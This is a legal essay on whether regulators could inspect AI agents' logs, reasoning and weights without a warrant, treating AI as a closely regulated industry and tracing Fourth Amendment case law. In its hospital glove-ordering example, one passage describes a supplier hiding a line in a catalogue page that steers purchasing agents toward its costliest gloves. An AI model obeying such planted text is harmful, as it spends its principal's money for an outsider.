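# Warrantless Inspection of AI Agents on the Model of Closely Regulated Industries

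## Administrative inspection, AI agents and the argument for joining them

An administrative search is an inspection by officials to check compliance with regulations, such as a fire marshal's inspection of a warehouse or a safety inspector's visit to a mine. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution governs these inspections as well as police searches for evidence of crime, and both ordinarily require a warrant if the owner objects. But the courts allow officials to inspect businesses without a warrant in a few "closely regulated" industries, which the state supervises so heavily that owners have a reduced expectation of privacy.

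An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, accounts or other software. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warned that agents can take several consequential actions in quick succession before a person notices. A regulator who later wants to know what happened has to rely on privately held records. Congress is already considering a related kind of compulsory access. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a briefing by the law firm King & Spalding, a 2026 Senate bill, S.5061, would require providers of covered frontier models (the most capable ones) to give the National Security Agency access to them. The bill concerns models and does little to settle whether officials could inspect working agents as they inspect mines, let alone whether they could do so continuously and examine the numbers inside the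 model.

### The warrant rule and the inspector at the door

The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" and adds that "no Warrants shall issue, but upon probable cause". A warrant is a judge's written permission to search, and it must describe the place and the things sought. In a criminal case, probable cause means good reason to believe that the evidence is in the place to be searched. Courts read the two clauses together to mean that a search of private property without consent is unreasonable unless officials have a warrant or the search fits one of a few defined exceptions.

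For a long time, this rule did not apply to inspectors. According to Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases*, some early courts applied the amendment only to criminal investigations. The Supreme Court later asked only whether an inspection was reasonable overall. In *Frank v. Maryland* (1959), the Court voted five to four to uphold the conviction of a Baltimore homeowner who had refused to let a health inspector in. The majority thought such inspections touched only the "periphery" of what the Constitution protects.

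Eight years later the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Frank* in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). On a routine annual visit, a San Francisco housing inspector had learned that a tenant was living on the ground floor, where the building's permit did not allow residence. The tenant refused entry three times because nobody had a warrant, and the city prosecuted him for refusing, an offence that carried up to six months in jail. The majority agreed that a housing inspection is less hostile than a police search, but found it strange that a person should be fully protected only when suspected of a crime. It was mainly concerned that the tenant could not tell whether enforcing the code required inspecting his home, how far the inspector could lawfully go, or whether the inspector had proper authority. He could challenge any of this only by refusing entry and risking a conviction.

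San Francisco replied that public safety depends on inspection. The Court accepted that, but the issue was whether inspectors could enter without a warrant. The answer depended partly on whether the burden of getting one would frustrate the purpose of the inspection, and nobody had argued that it would for housing codes. The Court left room for prompt action without a warrant in emergencies, such as the seizures of spoiled food and the quarantines that earlier cases had allowed.

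The U.S. Supreme Court gave businesses the same protection that day in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967). The owner of a locked warehouse had refused to admit a fire inspector during a citywide canvass and received a suspended fine of $100. The majority compared the inspection with a subpoena, an agency's written demand for a company's books. A subpoena must be limited in scope, relevant and specific, and the company can have a court review it before facing any penalty for refusal. The majority saw no reason to give a company less protection against an inspector's entry than against a subpoena. It added two reservations that matter for AI. Officials may reasonably inspect businesses in many more situations than homes, and the majority did not question licensing schemes that require an inspection before a business opens or a product goes on sale.

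### What an administrative warrant requires

If inspectors had needed the same probable cause as the police, routine inspection would have ended, because faulty wiring can't be seen from the street and the occupant may not know about it. The Court in *Camara* avoided this by changing what probable cause means for an inspection. A judge may issue an administrative warrant without any suspicion of the particular owner if there are reasonable standards for choosing places to inspect and the place meets them. The standards can rest on the time since the last visit, the type of building or the condition of the neighbourhood.

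In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court required a federal agency to get a warrant for inspections but made the warrant easy to get. An inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces workplace safety, arrived at a plumbing and electrical business in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the business; it had turned up in the agency's selection process. The owner refused entry, and the Court ruled that the agency needed a warrant. The agency could get one by showing that it had picked the business under a general plan based on neutral facts, such as how employees are spread across industries and how often each area needs a visit. An owner learns from such a warrant that a neutral officer has found the inspection reasonable and lawful, and what the inspector may look at. The agency can still surprise the owner, because it can get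 the warrant without notice and return unannounced.

Three U.S. Supreme Court justices dissented in 1967, and their complaint has some force. Justice Tom Clark called the instrument a "newfangled" warrant and expected magistrates to rubber-stamp it. A judge who checks an inspection plan will turn down few inspections, but the check stops officials from picking targets out of spite, which a general duty to admit inspectors does not. Clark also predicted many refusals. In San Francisco, where the law had required people to admit inspectors, fewer than ten refused in a year. In Portland, Oregon, where home inspections were voluntary, occupants refused 2,540 of 16,171 visits. By 1978 the government could not show that refusal was widespread among employers. These records are a poor guide to how a few AI companies with large legal departments and valuable secrets would respond.

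Even without the closely regulated exception, an AI regulator with an administrative warrant would not have to wait for evidence of wrongdoing. Congress could let an agency draw up a neutral plan, such as inspecting every developer above a certain size once a quarter, and take it to a judge. Advocates of warrantless inspection therefore have to show how this procedure would undermine inspections.

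An inspector of AI agents would mostly want records, and the nearest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015). A Los Angeles ordinance required hotels to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. A hotelier who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down the requirement to show the records on demand because hotels had no chance of precompliance review, in which a neutral decision maker considers the demand before any penalty for refusing it. It did not strike down the duty to keep the records. A law could likewise require companies to log what their agents do, and that duty could survive even if a court struck down officials' power to read the logs on demand.

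The closely regulated exception removes the warrant requirement altogether. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned in *Barlow's* that some trades have such a history of oversight that a proprietor can have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the stock, and that anyone who enters such a trade knows this. The Court has recognised four: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running an automobile junkyard. Even in these trades, a warrantless scheme must pass the three-part test of *New York v. Burger* (1987), which covers the government's interest, the need to do without warrants and the safeguards that replace them. Before AI agents became common, *Curing Administrative Search Decay* (Hans, 2018) examined the wider administrative search doctrine as a basis for governments' requests for data from technology companies such as Uber and Airbnb.

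### What there is to inspect: one order of surgical gloves

An AI agent is built around a model, usually a language model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system built on such a model that takes in information, keeps track of its state over several turns, carries out plans and changes its surroundings through tools or other agents. The developer trains the model, the operator deploys the agent and answers for its use, and the user gives it instructions. A cloud host may own the machines it runs on.

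Suppose a hospital runs a purchasing agent on a developer's model. A supply manager types a request to reorder surgical gloves for the next month. The hospital's software adds standing instructions to buy only from approved suppliers and to get a person's approval for anything above $10,000, then sends both texts to the model as its prompt. The model writes out its reasoning about which facts it needs, then makes a tool call, a structured request to look up the stock. The software runs the query and returns the answer, 412 boxes. The model makes more calls to fetch two suppliers' catalogues, compares them in its reasoning, and makes another tool call to place an order for $18,600. The software holds the order until the manager clicks "approve", then sends it.

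| Layer | In the glove order | Who holds it | What tends to happen to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The manager's request, the standing instructions | Hospital; developer while it serves the model | Hospital decides; developer may delete its copy |
| Tool calls and results | Stock query, catalogue pages, the order | Hospital; each supplier for its own part | Survive in pieces, in different systems |
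| Approvals | The manager's click and its time | Hospital | Usually kept, often apart from the agent's session |
| Written reasoning | The comparison of suppliers | Developer; hospital if the developer passes it on | Often shortened to a summary or deleted |
| Activations | The numbers the model computes for each piece of text | Whoever runs the model | Gone within moments unless someone saves them |
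| Weights | The fixed numbers that training produced | Developer, or anyone who has downloaded an open model | Kept, though newer versions replace old ones |

An inspector's findings would depend on the layer inspected. If a supplier hid a line in its catalogue page telling purchasing agents to choose its most expensive gloves, the order and the approval would look normal. The line itself would appear only in the result of the tool call, though the agent's reasoning might mention it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the tool call as the critical moment because that is when a model's plan becomes an action. A valid password shows that the agent could place the order, but not that the manager had delegated that particular purchase. The review finds few documented systems that can reliably trace each consequential action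 to a person, keep it within what that person delegated and let the person contest it later.

Much of the record may be missing by the time an inspector asks for it. Chan and colleagues explain that whoever runs the model can see all its inputs and outputs but may choose not to store them. Business customers worry about their secrets, and by 2024 some cloud providers were offering them contracts without logging, provided that software checked the traffic for abuse as it passed. Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. Terms have surely changed since, but under such a contract the provider would have no text of the glove order to show an inspector who came a week later.

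The hospital's own copy has a different weakness: the purchase order would carry a number, but the number would not lead back to the session behind it. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, describe the same problem for agents that produce software. They complain both that an agent's reasoning and tool calls vanish when its session ends and that the surrounding programs already keep transcripts. The second statement is more useful because it leads to their main point, that nothing ties the transcript to the result. Their remedy is a signed statement that links the two and names an accountable owner; naming a human reviewer is optional. The signature would reveal later tampering, but it would not prove that the record was complete or true, or stop someone from deleting it. Both work for JFrog, which sells tools for managing software releases, and they describe a design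 without reporting results from its use.

Inspectors would often learn little from the cloud host. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all let customers encrypt their data and hold the keys, according to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025). They also offer confidential computing, which runs the work inside isolated hardware that the host's staff cannot see into. A host whose customer used these protections could report who paid and how much computing they used, but could not read the manager's request.

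Activations are too large to store routinely. An imaginary model with 100 layers, each producing 10,000 numbers for every token (a word or part of one), would produce a million numbers per token, or two megabytes at two bytes each. If the glove order took 200,000 tokens, its activations would fill about 400 gigabytes, while the text would fit in roughly one megabyte. But someone with the same weights and the exact text can recompute the activations very closely by running the model over the text again, so a full log and an archived copy of the weights would preserve most of what an inspector needs.

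If the hospital instead downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines, it holds every layer itself. Inspectors would then find nothing about the gloves at the developer.

### The argument in five premises

The argument for inspecting AI agents without a warrant, as the government does with mines and gun shops, rests on five claims. Each can fail independently, and the consequences depend on which one fails.

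1. The inspection is a search, so it needs a constitutional justification. If the company freely consents, or if a court finds that nobody has a protected interest in the records, this premise fails and the government comes out ahead, because it needs no exception.

2. Developing or deploying AI is a closely regulated industry. If it is not, officials fall back on administrative warrants and subpoenas. A court could also split the premise, and hold that the developer is in such an industry while a hospital does not join it by letting an agent buy gloves.

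3. A statute can meet the *Burger* test. A badly drafted law could fail even if AI belonged on the list beside mining, and Congress could then try again with tighter limits on the inspectors.

4. The exception covers continuous monitoring. A court might allow an inspector to visit the hospital four times a year and read stored logs, yet refuse a permanent feed of every prompt and order to a government office.

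5. The exception reaches internal states, meaning the model's written reasoning and its activations, along with the weights behind them. If it stops short of them, inspectors could still read the prompts, tool calls and approvals, but would need a warrant or the developer's consent to examine what the model computed before it placed the order.

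## Whose privacy an inspection of an AI agent touches

An inspector who opened the log of the hospital's purchasing agent would see the supply manager's requests word for word, the hospital's prices and perhaps some of the developer's trade secrets. If the hospital also let the agent read its email, the log might contain information about patients. Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so anyone who objects to a search has to show an interest of their own. A court would therefore have to decide separately whether the inspection is a search of the developer, the operator, the user or even the agent itself.

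### Two tests for a search

According to the Congressional Research Service's briefing for Congress, *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), courts find a search when officials physically intrude on protected property to get information, or when they violate an expectation of privacy that a person actually holds and society accepts as reasonable.

The leading modern case on physical intrusion is *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which police put a GPS tracker on a suspect's car. The privacy test comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which investigators recorded a man's calls from a public telephone booth. The Court found that this was a search even though the investigators never entered the booth.

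Either test could apply at the hospital, depending on how the inspector gets the log. An inspector who walks into the server room and copies the disk holding it has intruded on the hospital's property. If the inspector instead reads the log over a network from a government office, there is no physical intrusion, so the hospital would have to rely on *Katz*.

Companies can fairly easily show a privacy interest in the records they keep themselves, as the hotels did in *Patel*. The developer has the same kind of interest in its own files, and the hospital has one in its own copy of the log. Closely regulated status would reduce that interest, perhaps enough to make a warrantless inspection reasonable, but the inspection would still be a search.

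The harder cases involve information that one party has given to another. The hospital's prompts are on the developer's servers, and a patient's message may be on both the hospital's servers and the developer's.

### From bank slips to phone locations

Under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to others. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cancelled cheques and deposit slips, because he had given them to the bank and its employees saw them in the ordinary course of business. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same rule to the telephone numbers a person dials. Without limits, the doctrine would leave users of hosted agents with almost no Fourth Amendment claim, since using such an agent requires sending text to another company.

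The Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained a suspect's location records from his phone companies without a warrant. The Court held that getting seven days of such records was a search. It reasoned that location records reveal far more about a person's life than bank slips do, and that people do not really "share" these records, because a phone produces them simply by working and hardly anyone can do without a phone. But the Court called its ruling narrow and otherwise left the doctrine in place.

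The Supreme Court moved the limit again on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000, apparently while carrying a phone. Police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about the phones inside a virtual boundary. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union in the hour around the robbery. The police cut the list to nine, received two hours of movements for each, and then asked for three names, one of which was Okello Chatrie's. The data came from Location History, an optional Google service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres.

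Six of the nine justices found that there had been a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of them, and Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result for different reasons. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to matter. Kagan answered that the police could pick any two hours from a database of everyone's movements, so the short window hardly limited their power. The government also pointed out that Chatrie had switched the service on himself. But almost everything people do on a phone requires a similar step, and Google had pressed users to turn the service on without telling them how much it would record. Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

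The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid and sent that question back to the court of appeals. In a part of his dissent that no other justice joined, Justice Samuel Alito objected that the majority's reasoning has no obvious limit. He asked whether police would now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments, and why bank records remain unprotected when they can reveal just as much as a phone's location.

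### Whether a log belongs to the user

Alito's examples are close to what agents do. Suppose a woman uses an agent on her phone to answer mail, renew prescriptions and sort out her bank statements. The Supreme Court majority compared Location History with emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they sit on Google's servers. Her agent's log would contain copies of such things. It would make little sense for an email to be protected in her mailbox but lose that protection once she asked an agent to reply. The log also reaches back in time and covers everyone who uses the service, two of the majority's main worries about location data. After *Chatrie*, asking for only one afternoon of the log would still be a search.

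The best argument on the other side is that people who share data with an agent want it used, but this reasoning would also have denied protection to users of Google's Location History. Kagan wrote that Chatrie had not shared his location in the normal sense of wanting a third party to see or use it, whereas someone who gives an agent her mail does want it used. On this view the developer resembles the bank in *Miller*, which dealt with its customers and did not merely store their papers. It matters little that a machine reads the mail, because in *Smith* the Court gave no weight to the phone company's replacement of its operators with switching equipment. But Location History users kept their protection even though Google used the data to improve its apps and they used it themselves to look up old trips.

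A second difficulty is that much of an agent's work is commerce. Alito thought that purchase histories and payment logs still fall squarely under the third-party doctrine, and the majority left *Miller* in place. Officials might therefore get a purchase record from the seller without the buyer having any right to object, but still need to justify reading about the same purchase in the buyer's agent log. One defense of this difference is that the log also shows what the buyer asked about, rejected and changed her mind about.

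It is uncertain how far the idea of a user's "own" data will extend. An opinion piece, MS Now's *The Supreme Court stood up for privacy — but only to a point*, complains that the majority "gestured at ownership without resting on it". Gorsuch would have relied on ownership, replacing the *Katz* test with the question of whether officials searched a person's "papers" or "effects", an old word for personal property. He thought Chatrie's data qualified because Google's terms called it "your" information, let him edit, export and delete it, and promised to keep intruders out. This approach would make the contract important for AI agents too. A customer who can export and delete a log would have a good claim to it, while a user who can't see the log would have a weaker one, though Gorsuch did not insist on complete ownership.

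As of May 2026, no federal court appeared to have decided whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories, according to the Congressional Research Service. Lawyers who have read *Chatrie* expect it to affect that question. The law firm WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* predicts that courts will be more likely to protect material the more a user treats it as his own or the more it reveals about him. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), a University of North Carolina commentary, says there is serious doubt whether the third-party doctrine can survive for digital information at all.

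Before *Chatrie* came out, the Stanford writer Pfefferkorn noted in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that many lower courts read *Carpenter* narrowly. They could do the same again. Even so, a court would probably protect what people write to an agent and the private documents it opens for them. Billing records and counts of requests look much more like the numbers dialled in *Smith*.

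### A regulated company and its customers

If users have a privacy interest of their own, the comparison with mines and gun shops fits them poorly. The closely regulated exception is based on the idea that a business accepted the oversight when it entered the trade. A developer might be in that position one day, and perhaps a hospital that deploys agents. But a patient who messages the hospital about a rash has not entered any trade, so the reasoning behind the exception does not obviously lower the patient's expectation of privacy.

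Advocates of inspection can reply that inspectors already read about customers. A gun dealer's sales records name the buyers, and inspectors look at them without asking the buyers first, so a customer's name in a record does not by itself block an inspection. But those records are short, the law makes the dealer keep them, and a buyer who fills in the form can expect officials to see it. They are closer to the bank slips in *Miller* than to an agent's log, which can contain the buyer's letters.

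They can also point out that *Chatrie* was about the police. The Supreme Court majority tied its warrant requirement to searches for evidence of a crime, and Alito listed both *Camara* and *Burger* among decisions that let legislatures set reasonable rules for searches. So reading users' logs to check a company's compliance could be a search and still be lawful without the kind of warrant police need. That seems right, but *Camara* still required an administrative warrant. It would be natural to require one for users' content too, even if inspectors could read the company's own records without one.

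Users may never get the chance to make this argument. Alito noted that Chatrie could not rely on the privacy of people in a church inside the boundary, because nobody may assert another person's Fourth Amendment rights in a motion to suppress evidence. A developer that tried to turn an inspector away by citing its users' privacy would face the same obstacle. The users could go to court themselves, but only if they found out about the inspection. *Patel* likewise concerned the rights of hotels, not of their guests.

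In practice, people often depend on the company to object on their behalf. The officers in *Chatrie* first asked for further data and account details on all 19 devices, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in her concurrence that they narrowed their request only because Google insisted. A developer that risked a penalty for refusing an inspector would be less able to insist on a narrower request.

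### Reading users' data through the cloud host

An inspector could also turn to the cloud host. Lu examined this route in 2025, before *Chatrie*, when discussing rules that would make hosts report on the training of large models. Much of her argument also applies to agents that run on the same machines.

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. A host may search its customers' files for its own reasons and give the government what it finds. But if it searches mainly to help the government, courts treat it as the government's instrument and apply the amendment to the search. Courts use different tests to decide when a company is acting for the government. Some consider whether officials knew of the search and went along with it, and what the company intended. Others consider, among other things, whether the government compelled the search. In 2020 a federal appeals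 court held that Google was acting privately when it compared users' files with known images of child sexual abuse, because the law required Google to report such images but not to look for them.

Lu draws the line for AI in roughly the same place. A host remains a private party if it only has to report misuse it already knows about. But if a law required it to go through customers' training data, which the big hosts do not appear to do now, a court might well treat the host's search as the government's. Gorsuch's opinion in *Chatrie* supports her. He thought the government searched Chatrie's data when it compelled Google to go through it, before any officer looked at the results.

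This matters for the hospital because the same software could be lawful or unlawful depending on who ordered it. The Fourth Amendment doesn't apply if the developer screens prompts for abuse to protect its own business, but the screening probably needs a constitutional justification if a statute orders the developer to screen every prompt for violations and report them. Two federal appeals courts have held that officials went beyond a company's own search when they opened automatically flagged material that none of its employees had viewed, and two others have disagreed. An inspector who opened a flagged prompt that nobody at the developer had read would raise the same disputed question.

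Lu also separates usage figures from content. A host records how much computing a customer buys so that it can bill them, and those figures probably fall under the third-party doctrine. She thinks customers keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in their content, especially when they encrypt it, and likens encryption to locking a container. The law professor Orin Kerr took the opposite view in 2001, arguing that encrypted text, like text in a foreign language, doesn't gain protection just because officials can't read it. This disagreement matters less after *Chatrie*, because the Court protected Location History data even though Google could read it.

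Courts are split on whether the government can rely on a provider's terms of service to justify a search. In 2020 a federal judge in California held that a man had consented to Microsoft's search of his cloud folders by accepting its terms. A federal appeals court had ruled the other way in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), holding that customers kept a reasonable expectation of privacy in their emails even though the provider's terms gave it access. A law could require every developer to mention inspectors in its terms, but that would be a weak basis for saying that millions of users had agreed, because consent must be voluntary and most people don't read the terms.

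Finally, Lu argues under the First Amendment that the government would be compelling speech if it forced hosts to write decryption tools, though it could probably require plain factual reports of computing use. So an inspection law that needed hosts to break their own encryption would face constitutional challenges over users' privacy and hosts' speech, and the closely regulated exception doesn't answer either challenge.

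### The Stored Communications Act

Congress has also restricted access to stored messages, partly out of concern that the Constitution might not protect them. The Stored Communications Act limits when companies that carry or store electronic communications may disclose them. Officials need anything from a subpoena to a warrant, depending on what they want.

Pfefferkorn argues that the Act requires a warrant for the prompts people send to a hosted model and for the answers they get back. Her main point is that a communication doesn't need a person at the other end. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication, and have counted things like search queries as its "contents". A prompt is much like a search query. The same reasoning extends to tool calls, since the hospital's agent does what a browser does when it requests a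 catalogue page from a supplier's server.

Federal investigators seem to agree about prompts. In September 2025 they obtained a warrant for OpenAI's records on a suspect they knew only by a username and a few exchanges with ChatGPT. The application cited the Act. Pfefferkorn concedes that the officer may just have copied the wording from a template, so this is weak evidence of a considered government position. But the FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts from xAI, and OpenAI's policy is to release users' content to law enforcement only for a warrant or its equivalent. xAI's looser policy also mentions subpoenas.

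The Act would be a smaller obstacle to inspection than the Constitution, because Congress could exempt inspectors in the same law that set up the inspections. The Act would mainly stop an agency that tried to read users' prompts under its existing powers, or a state that set up its own inspections. It also covers providers more clearly than their customers. A hospital that stores its own agent's log is probably just a customer, so the Act might not apply to an inspector who got the log from the hospital.

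### Whether the agent has a right of its own

The Fourth Amendment protects "the right of the people" (text reprinted in Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). No American court appears to have counted an AI system among "the people". In law, an AI agent is software that somebody owns or licenses. It has no property on which an inspector could trespass, and society does not currently recognise an expectation of privacy for it.

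The most serious argument to the contrary is that companies are not human either, yet the Court has protected them since at least the warehouse case, so the word "people" cannot by itself exclude everything that isn't a person. But protecting a company also protects the people who own it and work in it. The people around an AI agent already have claims of their own, so a separate right for the agent would add something only if the law recognised interests that belonged to the agent alone. Gorsuch's approach suggests one way this might begin. If a state let AI systems own property, they would have "effects", and a court would have to decide whether they were also among "the people".

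### Two logs at the hospital

The first premise holds for the glove order. The developer has a privacy interest in its own systems, and the hospital has one in its own log. The hospital's claim to the copy on the developer's servers is less certain, because *Chatrie* concerned the private life of a man with a phone, and these are purchasing records. The supply manager typed the request as part of the job and would have little personal privacy to protect. The interests therefore belong almost entirely to companies, and the closely regulated exception could reduce them if AI qualified for it.

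Suppose the hospital lets patients talk to the agent. A pregnant woman writes from her phone to ask whether her antidepressant is safe, and the agent opens her chart, checks her insurance and books an appointment. All of that goes into the log. She has a strong privacy claim. The government could argue that she gave the information to the hospital voluntarily, as the bank customer did in *Miller*, but Gorsuch doubted that most Americans think they have no privacy in records their doctors hold, and the majority's reasons for protecting Location History apply at least as well to her messages. Regulation of the hospital or the developer would not obviously weaken her claim.

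Without reading the patient's words, an inspector could still check which tools the agent used, when it used them, and whether a nurse approved the booking. The hospital could have its software remove the text before handing over the log. But if the inspector wanted to know whether the agent had given her dangerous advice, someone would have to read the conversation. The government would then need her consent, an administrative warrant, or some justification other than the hospital's or the developer's line of business.

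## What makes an industry closely regulated, and whether AI is one

The U.S. Supreme Court has never said exactly what makes an industry closely regulated. It decided six main cases between 1970 and 2015 and relied on a different feature of the industry in almost every one. Lower courts now weigh those features against each other, which leaves much room to argue about whether AI qualifies.

### From liquor to hotels

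In *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), a case about Kansas dog kennels, the Tenth Circuit reviewed these cases in order, starting with *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970). A federal tax agent who was a guest at a party in New York noticed a possible violation of the liquor tax laws by the caterer. Agents later returned and asked the company's president to unlock the liquor storeroom. He refused, so one of them broke the lock and took bottles that they suspected someone had illegally refilled. The Supreme Court held that Congress could authorise warrantless inspections of liquor businesses because they had a long history. Laws in England and the American colonies had allowed them, and Congress gave tax officials the same power over distillers in 1791, the year the states ratified the Fourth Amendment. But the agents had gone too far, because when a dealer refused entry, the statute only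 let the government fine the dealer, not break in.

In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), the Court extended the exception to gun dealers. A policeman and a Treasury agent visited a pawnshop operator who held a federal licence to deal in sporting weapons. He asked whether they had a warrant, and they told him that they did not need one. He then opened his gun storeroom, where they found two sawed-off rifles that his licence did not cover. The Court admitted that gun regulation was not as deeply rooted as liquor regulation, since the Gun Control Act dated only from 1968, but it reasoned that inspections were urgently needed. Officials can't trace weapons or prevent sales to dangerous buyers without frequent surprise visits. Surprise matters less in housing inspections, because a landlord would struggle to hide or repair bad wiring quickly. The Court also reasoned that dealers had notice, because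 anyone who accepts a federal licence knows that inspectors will look at his stock and records. Every year the government also sent each dealer a copy of the laws describing his duties and the inspector's powers.

The government then tried to extend this reasoning to most of the economy. In *Barlow's* (1978), the case of the Idaho plumbing and electrical business, it argued that the firm was closely regulated because federal wage and hour laws applied to it. Those laws apply to every business in interstate commerce, and the Court rejected the argument. It described the liquor and gun cases as "responses to relatively unique circumstances".

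*Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) is the most useful of the six for AI because the Court discussed new industries. A federal inspector went to a company's stone quarries to check whether it had corrected earlier violations, and the company's president demanded a warrant. The mine safety law required at least four inspections a year of underground mines and two of surface mines, with no advance notice. The Court upheld the law because Congress had found mining to be among the most hazardous industries in the country, and because the rules were so pervasive and regular that any owner would expect inspectors. The company objected that federal regulation of quarries had begun only in 1966. The Court replied that how long an industry has been regulated often matters but can't be the only test. Otherwise, the government could never carry out warrantless inspections in a new and dangerous industry such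 as nuclear power.

In *Burger* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted much less extensive regulation. At about noon on 17 November 1982, five plainclothes officers from a police auto crimes unit entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn, an open lot behind a high metal fence. They asked for his licence and his "police book", a record of vehicles and parts that state law required him to keep. He had neither. The officers copied identification numbers from several vehicles and parts, found through a police computer that some were stolen, and arrested him.

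Six justices held that dismantling vehicles was a closely regulated business. Operators needed a licence, had to keep the police book and display their registration number, and faced criminal penalties for breaking the rules. Many other states had similar laws. New York's law dated only from 1973 and its inspection clause from 1979, but the majority pointed out that car junkyards were fairly new too. It also treated them as a new branch of the junk trade, which officials in New York City and Brooklyn had been able to inspect without a warrant for at least 140 years.

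Justice William Brennan, dissenting, found this unconvincing. He observed that New York required little of vehicle dismantlers beyond registering, paying a fee and keeping records, as countless ordinary trades must. The state had no rules on the condition of the premises, the equipment or the method of work, while federal rules for mines covered these in detail. He refused to count the inspections themselves as evidence of close regulation because that would use the inspections to justify themselves. He thought that if junkyards qualified as closely regulated, few businesses would not. Justice Thurgood Marshall joined the whole dissent, and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor joined this part.

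The Court came closer to Brennan's view in *Patel* (2015), the case about hotel guest records. Los Angeles hotels had to hold a licence, collect taxes, post their rates and meet sanitary standards. Five justices thought that if such general rules were enough, almost any business would qualify. The city also cited centuries of law about inns, but a duty to give paying guests a bed is different from a duty to let officials search. The majority added that each of the four industries the Court had recognised as closely regulated posed a clear and significant risk to the public, and that hotels did not.

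Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas. He argued that officials had searched inns without warrants at the time of the founding and that cities had regulated them heavily ever since. Lower courts had also recognised far more than four industries as closely regulated. He rejected the majority's point about danger because he thought the exception depended on what people expect when they enter a trade, not on the harm the trade might cause. Scalia wanted to allow the hotel inspections, but his test would help an AI developer resist inspection. It disregards danger, which is the best argument for inspecting AI companies, and people who founded one before 2025 had little reason to expect inspections.

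### How lower courts widened the category

The Institute for Justice, a law firm that sues governments over warrantless inspections, has collected decisions that apply the closely regulated label to barbershops, day cares, funeral homes, banks, nursing homes, insurance companies, taxidermists, convenience stores and sellers of rabbits for research. It's an advocate's list, and it mixes federal appeals decisions with rulings by trial courts and state courts. Sixteen of its 18 main cases predate *Patel*, so courts might decide some of them differently now. The court that allowed inspections of day cares also cautioned that needing a licence does not by itself make a business pervasively regulated.

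Judges also disagree about whether an industry must be dangerous to count as closely regulated. The Tenth Circuit has said that, since *Patel*, the Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits have treated danger as one factor among several, while the Eighth Circuit seems to require it. Under either approach, an industry that could cause mass casualties is easier to classify as closely regulated than barbershops are.

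The outcome can depend on how broadly a court defines the industry. In 2019 the Eighth Circuit placed a man in commercial trucking even though he used his dump truck only in connection with his own ranch and was exempt from most trucking rules. It reasoned that weight limits, licensing standards and safety rules still applied to his truck, which could damage the highway as much as any other. The Fifth Circuit defined the industry more narrowly in 2023, when the government wanted charter boats to carry a device that reported their location. The trial judge had upheld the requirement, reasoning that fishing in general is closely regulated. The appeals court held that the relevant industry was charter-boat fishing, which federal law treats separately and which accounts for a tiny part of the catch.

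### Thirty-four years of inspecting kennels

Scott Johnson trains bird dogs for their owners on the Kansas homestead where he lives with his wife, Harlene Hoyt. State law let inspectors arrive without notice, imposed a $200 charge if nobody made the premises available within 30 minutes, and treated acceptance of a licence as consent to inspection. The couple sued. A trial judge dismissed the case, but the Tenth Circuit revived their Fourth Amendment claim in 2024.

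The appeals court drew four factors from the Supreme Court's cases:

- the history of warrantless inspections in the industry
- how extensive and intrusive the regulations are
- whether other jurisdictions regulate it in a similar way
- whether the industry would threaten public welfare if left unregulated

The court also followed the Fifth Circuit in defining the industry narrowly. Kansas licensed boarding and training kennels separately from breeders and pet shops. The kennels also differed in practice, because dog owners monitor the trainer and will take their business elsewhere if he neglects the dogs. The court found that 34 states regulated pet businesses of some kind. Twenty of them covered boarding or training kennels, and only nine appeared to allow routine inspections of those kennels without a warrant or notice.

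The case went back for trial, and in June 2025 Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled for the couple in a decision published by animallaw.info as *Johnson v. Smith* (2025). Kansas did well on only one factor. Its rules on housing, cleaning, feeding and veterinary care were comprehensive and applied to a narrow group of businesses. But kennels had been open to warrantless inspection only since 1991, and 34 years was short compared with the 140 years of inspecting junk shops. A short history can be excused in a new and very hazardous industry, and the state argued that kennels were growing fast. Vratil answered that the industry had to have been new in 1991, and there was no evidence that it was. Kennels were not hazardous either. The state conceded that boarding and training dogs is not inherently dangerous, and its attorney general and livestock commissioner had originally opposed regulating boarding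 kennels.

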